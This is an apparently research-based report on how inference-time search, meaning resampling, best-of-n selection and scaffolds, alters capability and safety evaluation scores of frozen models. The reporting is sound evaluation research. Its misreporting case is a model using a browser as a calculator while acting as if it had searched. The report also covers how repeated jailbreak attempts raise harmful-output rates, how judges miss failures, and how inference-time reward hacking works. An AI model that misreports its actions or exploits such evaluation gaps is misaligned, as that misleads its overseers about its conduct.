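# How inference-time search undermines capability and safety evaluations of frozen models

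## Frozen models, search and what an evaluation score means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Its outputs depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network act on one another. Developers adjust the weights repeatedly during training. People then run the finished program on their own requests, a stage called inference. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by a large international group of experts, also distinguishes training from inference in this way.

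A frozen model is a model whose weights do not change between an evaluation and the use in question. Examples include downloaded weights that the user leaves unmodified and a fixed version called through a developer's interface. A frozen model's outputs can still vary. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token and, in ordinary use, draws one at random, so the same request can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Some variation remains even when the randomness setting (the "temperature") is zero, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. One cause is how a provider's servers process requests in batches.

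Inference-time search is any use of extra computation at run time to get better or different outputs from a frozen model. A user can vary four things without touching a weight:

- The number of samples. Drawing several outputs for the same request is resampling.
- The scorer, which is whatever the search uses to choose among outputs: a set of unit tests, a proof checker, or a reward model (a second model that rates answers). Drawing n outputs and keeping the one that the scorer ranks highest is best-of-n.
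- The token budget, the number of tokens that a run may read or write before it stops.
- The scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory, a loop of actions or helper agents. With a scaffold the model can work as an agent, and one complete run of an agent on a task is a trajectory.

Some systems update their weights while they work on a problem, and many users fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) before they use it. This report covers neither case, because changing the weights produces a different model from the one that was evaluated. Notes that an agent writes to a file and reads back later do not change the weights, and they count as search.

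### A standard evaluation, step by step

No evaluation procedure is strictly standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide in January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Evaluations still usually follow a recognisable sequence of steps, and at most of these steps a later user can choose differently from the evaluator.

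1. The evaluator picks a task set, often a public benchmark: exam questions, programming problems, or requests that the model ought to refuse. Search leaves this choice alone.
2. The evaluator writes the prompt and fixes the settings, such as the temperature and the amount of reasoning before an answer. A user can try hundreds of prompts and keep the one that works.
3. The evaluator decides on tools and a scaffold, or on none. A user can build a better scaffold a year later.
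4. The evaluator sets a token budget. Typical published budgets run from about 16,000 tokens for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, to as many as 16 million for the software engineering benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, by the reckoning of McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Their own experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed 10 million on HealthBench and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. A user can pay for as much.
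5. The evaluator fixes the number of attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, calls each attempt a trial and recommends several per task, because results vary between runs. An evaluator who averages five trials gets a steadier estimate of what one attempt achieves. A user who draws five outputs and keeps the best is doing something else with the same five.
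6. The evaluator grades the outputs, with an answer key, with tests, or with a judge. The judge is whatever the evaluator uses to grade an output, for instance as harmful or harmless; it is often another language model. A user cannot alter the evaluator's grades, but can put a scorer in front of the output and throw away the failures.

The scorer selects which output the search returns, and the judge grades that output for the evaluation, though the same program may do both jobs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly distinguishes generating outputs from evaluating them. It wants grading to be identical for every model, but allows evaluators to adapt prompts and settings to each model when the aim is to learn its best performance. Search is part of generation, which even careful evaluators do not hold constant.

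### Finding a correct answer and recognising it

The simplest score is pass@1, the share of tasks that the model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k in 2021 in their paper on Codex, an early code-writing model, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes how they estimate it. The evaluator draws n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. The estimate for that task is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct one. This equals 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if two of ten attempts are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only failures, so pass@5 is about 78%. The estimate assumes that the attempts are independent draws for the same prompt.

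A model's pass@1 score does not determine its pass@k score. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k, while a model that solves each task one time in ten scores 10% at k = 1 and almost 100% at k = 100. Further training can move scores at low and high k in opposite directions, which is why *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports scores from one attempt to 256.

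A high pass@k means that at least one of k samples is often correct. It reflects the capability available to a user only if a person or program can tell which sample that is. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems that any sample solves, from precision, how often the correct samples can be identified. Good unit tests can identify correct computer programs, and proof checkers can identify correct formal proofs, but math word problems lack such a check. On the MATH benchmark, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a reward model had to select the final answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Coverage was higher because the evaluators used the answer key to identify correct samples.

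In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), sixteen attempts included a correct answer for 68.93% of a hard set of geometry problems, but a rule that selected one answer from the same attempts was correct on only 37.99%. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a critical review, argues for measuring three quantities separately: coverage, selection accuracy when a correct answer is present, and the accuracy of the final answer. The third is the product of the other two, so the rule in the geometry case selected correctly on about 55% of the problems where a correct answer was available.

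A better scorer can close only part of the gap to a perfect score. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates three causes of failed selection in programming: the selection rule wastes information in the test results, the tests cannot distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, or none of the generated programs is correct. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, 57% of tasks still had no correct program after 500 attempts.

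The same difficulty arises inside a single long run. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. On the pass-or-fail benchmarks, they credited a run if any submission was correct, even when the model got no feedback on whether it had succeeded. When they counted only the first or the last submission of those runs, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, the models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

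### One model, three scores

A hypothetical example shows how much the protocol alone can change a score. A model faces 100 questions with short answers. It answers 20 of them correctly every time. On each of another 40, it gives the right answer one time in ten and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. It never answers the remaining 40 correctly.

| Protocol | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One attempt per question | 24% |
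| Twenty attempts; the evaluator has the answer key and counts any correct attempt | 55% |
| Twenty attempts; a program returns the most frequent answer | 20% |

A single attempt correctly answers the 20 easy questions and about four of the 40 middle ones. With twenty attempts, each middle question has an 88% chance of at least one right answer, which adds about 35 to the 20 easy ones. The vote scores lower than a single attempt because the common wrong answer wins on every middle question, leaving only the 20 easy ones correct.

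All three rows use the same weights. The relevant row depends on whether the user can check answers. If the questions were programming tasks and the user had reliable tests, 55% would be the figure to plan for. A user who couldn't check an answer would be better off asking once.

### Whether it can, and how often it does

Search affects capability tests and safety tests differently. A capability test checks whether a model can ever do something, such as break into a computer network. A safety test measures how often it does something it should not, such as help with a request for a weapon or delete a user's files without permission. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way "propensity evaluations" and excludes them from its guide.

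In a capability test, one real success outweighs many failures, so a low single-attempt score may mean only that the evaluator stopped early. In a safety test, the result is the rate of harmful outputs, and its meaning depends on how many times the model is sampled. A rate of one per thousand is reassuring for someone who sends one request, but someone who sends ten thousand should expect about ten harmful outputs. Anthropic defines pass^k as the probability that all k attempts succeed. This measure suits safety tests better than pass@k because, if success means behaving acceptably, it gives the probability that the model does so in every attempt. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed in three in a row only about 42% of the time.

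Being able to recognize a successful output also matters less consistently for safety than for capability. A novice who samples fifty sets of dangerous instructions still has to work out which set is accurate, and may not be able to. But if an agent deletes a database on its fiftieth run, the data is lost whether or not anyone was looking for that outcome.

### The elicitation gap and the safety case

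The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation got from a model and what better methods could get from the same model. Elicitation means drawing out abilities that a trained model already has. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several responses, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Evaluators can show only a minimum size for the gap, because nobody knows the best possible method. Tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final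 score, however, overstates the model's ability, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for separate sets of questions for tuning and for reporting.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. It also sketches what it calls an inability argument, which holds that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence for such an argument is largely a set of capability scores, so an elicitation gap directly weakens it. To allow for this, the sketch's scope includes a buffer for one year of expected improvement from scaffolding and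 prompting, and requires a new safety case once improvements exceed the buffer. The appropriate size of such a buffer is an empirical question.

### Kinds of evidence

Probability theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, chiefly how quickly a rare output becomes likely as someone repeats a request, but it cannot supply the probability of that output on a single attempt or guarantee that real attempts are independent. Controlled experiments keep the weights and tasks fixed and change the number of samples, the scorer, the budget or the scaffold, so they can attribute a change in score to search, at least for the models and tasks tested. Case reports describe large searches carried out for practical purposes. A single report can prove that a given model could achieve a result at a given expense, but such reports seldom include the number of failed searches. Surveys of papers,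 company frameworks and rules can establish how often evaluators disclose their protocol and what regulators ask of them, but measuring the elicitation gap for a particular model requires experiments on that model.

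## Probability: how repeated attempts make rare outputs likely

Suppose that a frozen model has a fixed probability p of producing some particular kind of output each time someone sends it a request. One attempt fails to produce it with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one occurrence is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The 88% in the hypothetical example above came from this formula, with p = 0.1 and N = 20. For a much rarer output, with p at 1 in 10,000, the chance that it appears at least once is 0.01% in a single attempt, about 9.5% in 1,000 attempts and about 63% in 10,000. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 attempts.

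When N × p is well below 1, the chance of at least one occurrence in N attempts is close to N × p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk. As N × p grows, the chance rises more slowly, because some sets of N attempts contain several occurrences while others contain none. The chance never exceeds N × p, even when the attempts are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

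*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour developers had almost no chance of observing in tests will appear fairly regularly at the scale of public use.

### What a clean test can rule out

An evaluator does not know the failure rate p in advance. If n independent tests produce no failures, the evaluator can reject, with 95% confidence, any p for which the probability of that result, (1 − p)^n, is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that p is below about 3 in 10,000.

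The 10,000 clean tests are weak assurance because they do not rule out a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would give a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 attempts. To keep that chance below 5%, the failure rate has to be below about 5.1 in a million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 580,000 clean tests, or 58 for every attempt in use. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 920,000 tests.

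Some methods reach rare events with fewer evaluations than random testing. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random requests, keep those with the most severe responses, generate variations on these, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, an output that becomes common only after three rounds has a probability of roughly one in a thousand. They used this method to estimate the probability of extremely long responses from twelve models, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs a program that can generate the requests and a score, such as response length, that measures how close a response is to the rare event. Because their requests are artificial, they present the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

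### When some requests are more vulnerable than others

So far, the at-least-once formula has treated all requests as equally vulnerable. But a model may comply with one harmful request half the time and with another almost never. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore give each request its own success rate θ, the probability that a judge grades a response to it as harmful. They assume that these rates follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its density at θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β).

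A request with rate θ resists N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that have resisted every attempt so far:

[Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When N is large, the second ratio is close to N^(−α), so the share of requests with at least one success is approximately

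1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

Earlier work on attacks had already found a power law of this kind by experiment, and the derivation gives a reason for it.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations, which gives a mean success rate of 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, per attempt. Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69 and 100^(−0.4) is about 0.158, so after 100 attempts the share of requests for which every attempt has failed is about 1.69 × 0.158, or 27%. At least one attempt has succeeded for the other 73%.

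| Attempts per request | If every request had the average rate | With α = 0.4, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73% |
| 1,000 | virtually 100% | 89% |

(The approximation fails for very small N, and at N = 1 it even gives a negative number. The figures for one and ten attempts come from the exact expression.)

If every request had the average success rate, practically all of them would succeed by the hundredth attempt. Fewer do, because a minority of easy requests accounts for much of that average. Those requests succeed early, and further attempts at them don't increase the number of requests that have succeeded.

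The requests that remain are those with rates near zero, and α determines how many of these there are. After N attempts, the survivors are mostly requests with rates below about 1/N. In the example, about 30% of requests have rates below 1 in 100, and about 12% have rates below 1 in 1,000, close to the 27% and 11% that resist 100 and 1,000 attempts. A small α puts many requests close to zero, so progress is slow. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the resisting share by 10^(−α): by 0.4 when α is 0.4, and by 0.1 when α is 1. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, contrary to its own formula.)

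The Beta law describes someone who keeps repeating one request. If every attempt instead uses a fresh request picked at random, each attempt succeeds with the average probability, and the at-least-once formula applies with that average. A company that wants to know whether any of its users will ever get a harmful response should use the average rate.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Estimating each request's success rate from 100 attempts and putting it into the at-least-once formula gives forecasts that are too low. A request with a true success rate of 1 in 500 has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts, which would make its estimated rate zero. Over 1,000 attempts, the same request has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

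Feng and colleagues instead find the α and β that make the observed counts for all requests together most probable. They then multiply the share of requests for which all n attempts failed by (n/N)^α to estimate the share for which all N attempts would fail. With α = 0.4, if all 100 attempts failed for 27% of requests, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 11%.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests with two models (OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two judges and three automated ways of producing attempts, for twelve combinations in all. To establish the true figures, they made 10,000 attempts at each request, then gave the estimator a random 100 of them. The mean error in the forecast for 1,000 attempts was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the simple method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the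 average of the twelve errors in the results table.

The largest error was about six points, a forecast of 82.5% where the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high, so the errors mostly understated the risk. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine combinations. The others tended to have too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded for the distribution to fit well, and the six-point error came from one of them.

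The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so single-attempt scores are a poor guide to success rates over many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method of generating attempts had a higher success rate than another on a single attempt but fell behind at 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, the first method had succeeded on 75% of requests and the second on 93%. The same judge graded both.

An evaluator who can make only a fixed number of attempts often learns more by testing more requests than by repeating each request more times. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

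Evaluators cannot tell from any such budget whether some requests never succeed. A plain Beta distribution implies that every request succeeds eventually. Feng and colleagues also give a version in which a fraction π of requests has a success rate of exactly zero, so the share of requests that succeed levels off at 1 − π. But 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 1 in 10,000, a difference that matters greatly to someone who can make 100,000 attempts.

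### Forecasting the most vulnerable requests

A deployment also brings new requests, some more dangerous than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst of these will be. For each test request, they measure the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in an ordinary test. When requests have different probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one occurrence is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few requests with high probabilities can account for most of it.

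The forecast works as follows:

1. Convert each request's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, note the approximate fraction of requests that score at least as high.
3. Plot the logarithm of that fraction against the score, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected in deployment. Convert the score there back into a probability.

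Suppose that one test request in 100 has a probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4). A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The worst of 10,000 requests should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

We can expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as flood heights. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns, and the one called the Gumbel distribution produces the line. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with how models improve during training, so it is a plausible assumption that needs checking against data.

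The main experiments used 100 to 1,000 test requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the result for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those outside the factor of ten missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

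Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a program can calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with real samples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. This was an easier test because the probabilities had to be large enough to show up in a few hundred samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes more precise estimates for individual requests, which could improve the forecast's inputs.

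In a similar exercise, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that forecasts made from 30% of a set of 7,725 requests were reliable for the other 70%. This is a mild test because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and the requests were paraphrases of 309 originals, so versions of the same question could appear in both sets.

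*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) put the Jones forecast to a harder test, using real user prompts with a toxicity label and measuring the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At each model's worst deployment size, the true probability of the worst request was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The test was very small, and picking the worst size for each model makes the result look as bad as possible. But using more test prompts did not always fix the problem. For a closely related score on one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000.

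Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to the failure of two conditions that the forecast needs. The line must stay straight far beyond the test data, and the test must contain the kinds of request that will turn out worst. In one of their constructed examples, 0.32% of requests are of a dangerous kind. A test of 44 requests usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary requests, so refitting it more carefully doesn't help.

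### Independence, changing requests and unreliable judges

Both forecasting methods, and the rule of three, depend on conditions that real use may not meet.

Tests are most obviously not independent when an evaluator reuses requests. Suppose that 1% of requests always produce a failure and the rest never do. An evaluator who picks 100 requests at random and tries each 100 times has a 37% chance of picking none of the bad ones and seeing no failures in 10,000 tests. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 0.03%, when the true average is 1%. The calculation should use a sample size of 100, because repeating a request in this example always gives the same result.

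Attempts are also not independent when each one draws on earlier failures. A user who reads each refusal and rewrites the request changes p at every step, probably increasing it, so a law for plain repetition does not cover this case. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt, but leave this to later work.

The mix of requests can also change between testing and deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two mixes can be almost identical by standard statistical measures while their worst cases differ by any amount. In their construction, only two requests in the whole deployment are of a new and riskier kind. In practice, Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially with the source of the requests.

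The best evidence on how much this matters with ordinary users comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). In this study, a new model wrote the next response in real ChatGPT conversations, and its rate of misbehaviour served as a forecast for its release. Across four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates later observed. Rates also varied within a single release, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, though updates to the system's instructions may explain part of this.

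The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned the model using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Over 10,000 responses, the at-least-once formula gives a 16% chance of seeing this behavior at the forecast rate and a 97% chance at the actual rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the live system; with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. So for ordinary chat, at least between successive models of one series, changes in what users asked added limited error to the forecasts. Their data are less informative about very rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of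 1 million.

Repetition also compounds judges' mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then after 1,000 attempts per request it will have flagged 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, changing only the judge raised the result at 1,000 attempts from 88.0% to 97.6% for one model and one method of producing attempts. Their law forecasts a given judge's verdicts, so an accurate forecast can still be wrong about actual harm.

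The rule of three gives a weaker bound when the judge misses failures. If the judge catches only half of them, n clean tests bound the failure rate at 6/n instead of 3/n, and the number of tests needed rises from 580,000 to nearly 1.2 million. Williams and colleagues warn that judges may miss deceptive behaviour more often in future, because their judges often have to read a model's written reasoning to detect it, and future models may reason less openly.

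## Choosing among outputs with an imperfect scorer

Repeated attempts make a rare output likely to appear in a batch, but a user who wants a single answer needs a scorer to pick it out. Most scorers make mistakes. In a capability test, these mistakes keep the result below what it would be if the best output in each batch were always chosen. In a safety test, a mistaken scorer can rank harmful outputs first.

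### How best-of-n changes what a model returns

Best-of-n draws n outputs for the same request and returns the one rated highest. The weights stay the same, and each draw follows the probabilities that the evaluator tested, but the returned output follows different probabilities because it is selected by its rating.

Ranking all the outputs a model might give by their rating assigns each one a percentile between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The highest-rated of n draws lands below percentile u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n, so the density of the highest-rated draw at u is n × u^(n−1). With n = 16, outputs at the top of the scale become 16 times as likely as in a single draw, and outputs at the median become about 2,000 times less likely.

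Best-of-n can return only outputs it has drawn. If a type of output has probability p in each draw, then by the at-least-once formula best-of-n returns it with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, and hence at most np. For an output with p = 1 in 10,000, best-of-16 returns it at most 0.16% of the time and best-of-1,000 at most 9.5%. The np bound means that best-of-n makes no output more than n times as probable as the base model does, a fact that Sriraman and Block (2026) use in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. If the scorer ranks this type of output last, best-of-n returns it only when all n draws are of that type, which has probability p^n.

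An evaluator can use this bound without knowing anything about the scorer, but doing so takes a lot of testing. To keep the rate below 1 in 1,000 for best-of-1,000 with any scorer, p has to be below about 1 in a million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million tests with no failures.

The bound also covers only selection among complete outputs. Suppose an agent's run has 20 steps, each with a 50% chance of going in some particular direction. All 20 steps go that way in about one in a million runs, so best-of-2 on whole runs returns such a run at most about twice in a million attempts. Drawing two options at every step takes the same compute. If the scorer always ranks that direction higher, each step goes that way 75% of the time, and all 20 steps do so in 0.3% of runs.

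### Measuring the change

The Kullback–Leibler divergence summarises in one number how far the search moves the model's outputs. For each output, take the natural logarithm of its probability under the search divided by its probability in a single draw. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs that the search returns. For best-of-n, the density above gives

log n − (n − 1)/n

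This expression gives a divergence of about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). As ratios, these mean that a typical returned output is about 6 times as probable under best-of-n as in a single draw at n = 16, and about 370 times as probable at n = 1,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the expression as an upper bound that is exact only under certain assumptions. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, best-of-n changes nothing and the divergence is zero.

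The divergence is an average, so it is a poor guide to rare outputs. Raising n from 16 to 1,000 roughly triples the divergence, but the maximum factor by which selection can increase a rare output's probability rises from 16 to 1,000.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the largest possible gain in average rating for a given divergence. They compared best-of-n and three common training methods with this limit on two tasks, summarising posts and responding safely to harmful prompts. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every n up to 10,000, while the training methods fell well short. A user with enough computation can therefore raise a frozen model's ratings very efficiently, whether or not the ratings are right.

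### When ratings rise and quality falls

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that a scorer rates the best-of-n output above a fresh single draw with probability n/(n + 1), which is 94% at n = 16 and 99.9% at n = 1,000. This formula holds for any scorer without ties, even one that assigns ratings at random, so a rising rating is not evidence of improvement.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) consider a search with a setting, such as n, that increases both the average rating and the divergence as it rises. They say inference-time reward hacking occurs if, beyond some threshold, average true quality is lower than at the threshold, even though the rating and the divergence keep rising. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The highest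 rating in a large batch is similarly likely to be an overestimate.

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a scorer with a known flaw. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and rated them with a reward model of the same size. They set true quality equal to the rating, except among the top-rated few per cent, where quality fell as the rating rose. As n grew, the true quality of the best-of-n output first rose and then fell. Even when the flaw affected only the top 5% of ratings, a well-tuned alternative rule achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n from about n = 50. At that n, there is a 92% chance that at least one draw falls in the top 5%, so best-of-n usually returns an output that the scorer has misrated.

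In their second experiment, they trained reward models with 44 million parameters to act as scorers, using between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of responses, in some cases with 25% label noise. Another reward model supplied the labels and served as the measure of true quality. They then used these scorers to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking appeared again, and where a scorer's ratings conflicted with true quality throughout, the best policy was not to select at all. These scorers are tiny by current standards, so the results support the general pattern better than any particular threshold.

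The pattern also appears when a reward model steers each token instead of choosing among finished responses. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), stronger steering raised the average rating, but the steered model's win-or-tie rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40%. A tight enough cap on each token's reward prevented this.

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it could improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, but it needs a further condition, for instance that true quality changes direction at most once as ratings increase. Otherwise, quality can change direction more than once as n grows. Suppose the good outputs are those in the bottom 30% of ratings and those between the 90th and 99th percentiles.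 Best-of-n then returns a good output 39% of the time at n = 1, 26% at n = 2, 70% at n = 20 and less than 1% at n = 500, so an evaluator who stopped at n = 20 would wrongly expect further gains.

### Softer selection rules

Several remedies make selection less aggressive. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(s × rating), where s sets the strength of selection. At s = 1, three outputs rated 1, 2 and 3 have chances of 9%, 24% and 67%. At s = 0 the choice is uniform, and as s grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues add Best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the number of samples, and HedgeTune, which finds the setting that maximizes true quality. HedgeTune needs outputs with both ratings and true quality scores, so a trustworthy judge has to score outputs at least once.

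Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule, which draws N outputs and picks one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. However large N is, this makes no output more than M times as probable as in a single draw. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, the rule picks from the top 50 and returns an output with p = 1 in 10,000 at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 9.5% for ordinary best-of-1,000.

Softer selection also gives up some of the benefit of a good scorer. Sriraman and Block prove an upper bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a better model. One term is proportional to n and to how often the scorer misjudges which of two ordinary outputs is better. The other shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain outputs as good as the better model's. They also prove that, in the worst case, no rule for choosing among samples does much better than best-of-n with a well-chosen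 n.

They measure success by the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the returned output is truly better than a single draw. The win rate is a weak measure of safety, because a disastrous output in one case per thousand lowers it by at most 0.1 percentage points. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give another example: a response that opens with a refusal and then provides malicious instructions might win against one that provides them without refusing.

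Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that a scorer's errors matter more to average quality as selection gets stronger. The rule that achieves the highest rating for a given divergence weights each output by e^(s × rating), where s is the strength of selection. If the scorer overrates an output by 3 points, that output gets about 20 times the weight it should have at s = 1, and about 400 times at s = 2. They describe the loss of true quality as growing exponentially, but if quality is bounded, the loss must level off once overrated outputs dominate.

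### Scorers that accept or reject

Many scorers give no rating and simply pass or fail each output, as unit tests do. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability p, and that the scorer accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. Of all attempts, a share p are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. An accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

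p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.05, and the scorer accepts every correct answer and a fraction f = 0.02 of wrong ones. An accepted answer is then correct with probability p/(p + (1 − p)f) = 0.05/0.069, or about 72%. This doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so more attempts make the scorer more likely to accept something, but don't make the accepted answer more likely to be right.

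*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the chance that a search over N attempts returns a correct answer. The formula multiplies the 72% by the chance that the scorer accepts at least one attempt.

| Attempts | Batch contains a correct answer | Search returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 72% |
| 1,000 | virtually 100% | 72% |

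For the first ten attempts, choosing outputs with the imperfect scorer works almost as well as choosing them with an answer key. By 100 attempts, more attempts no longer improve the results.

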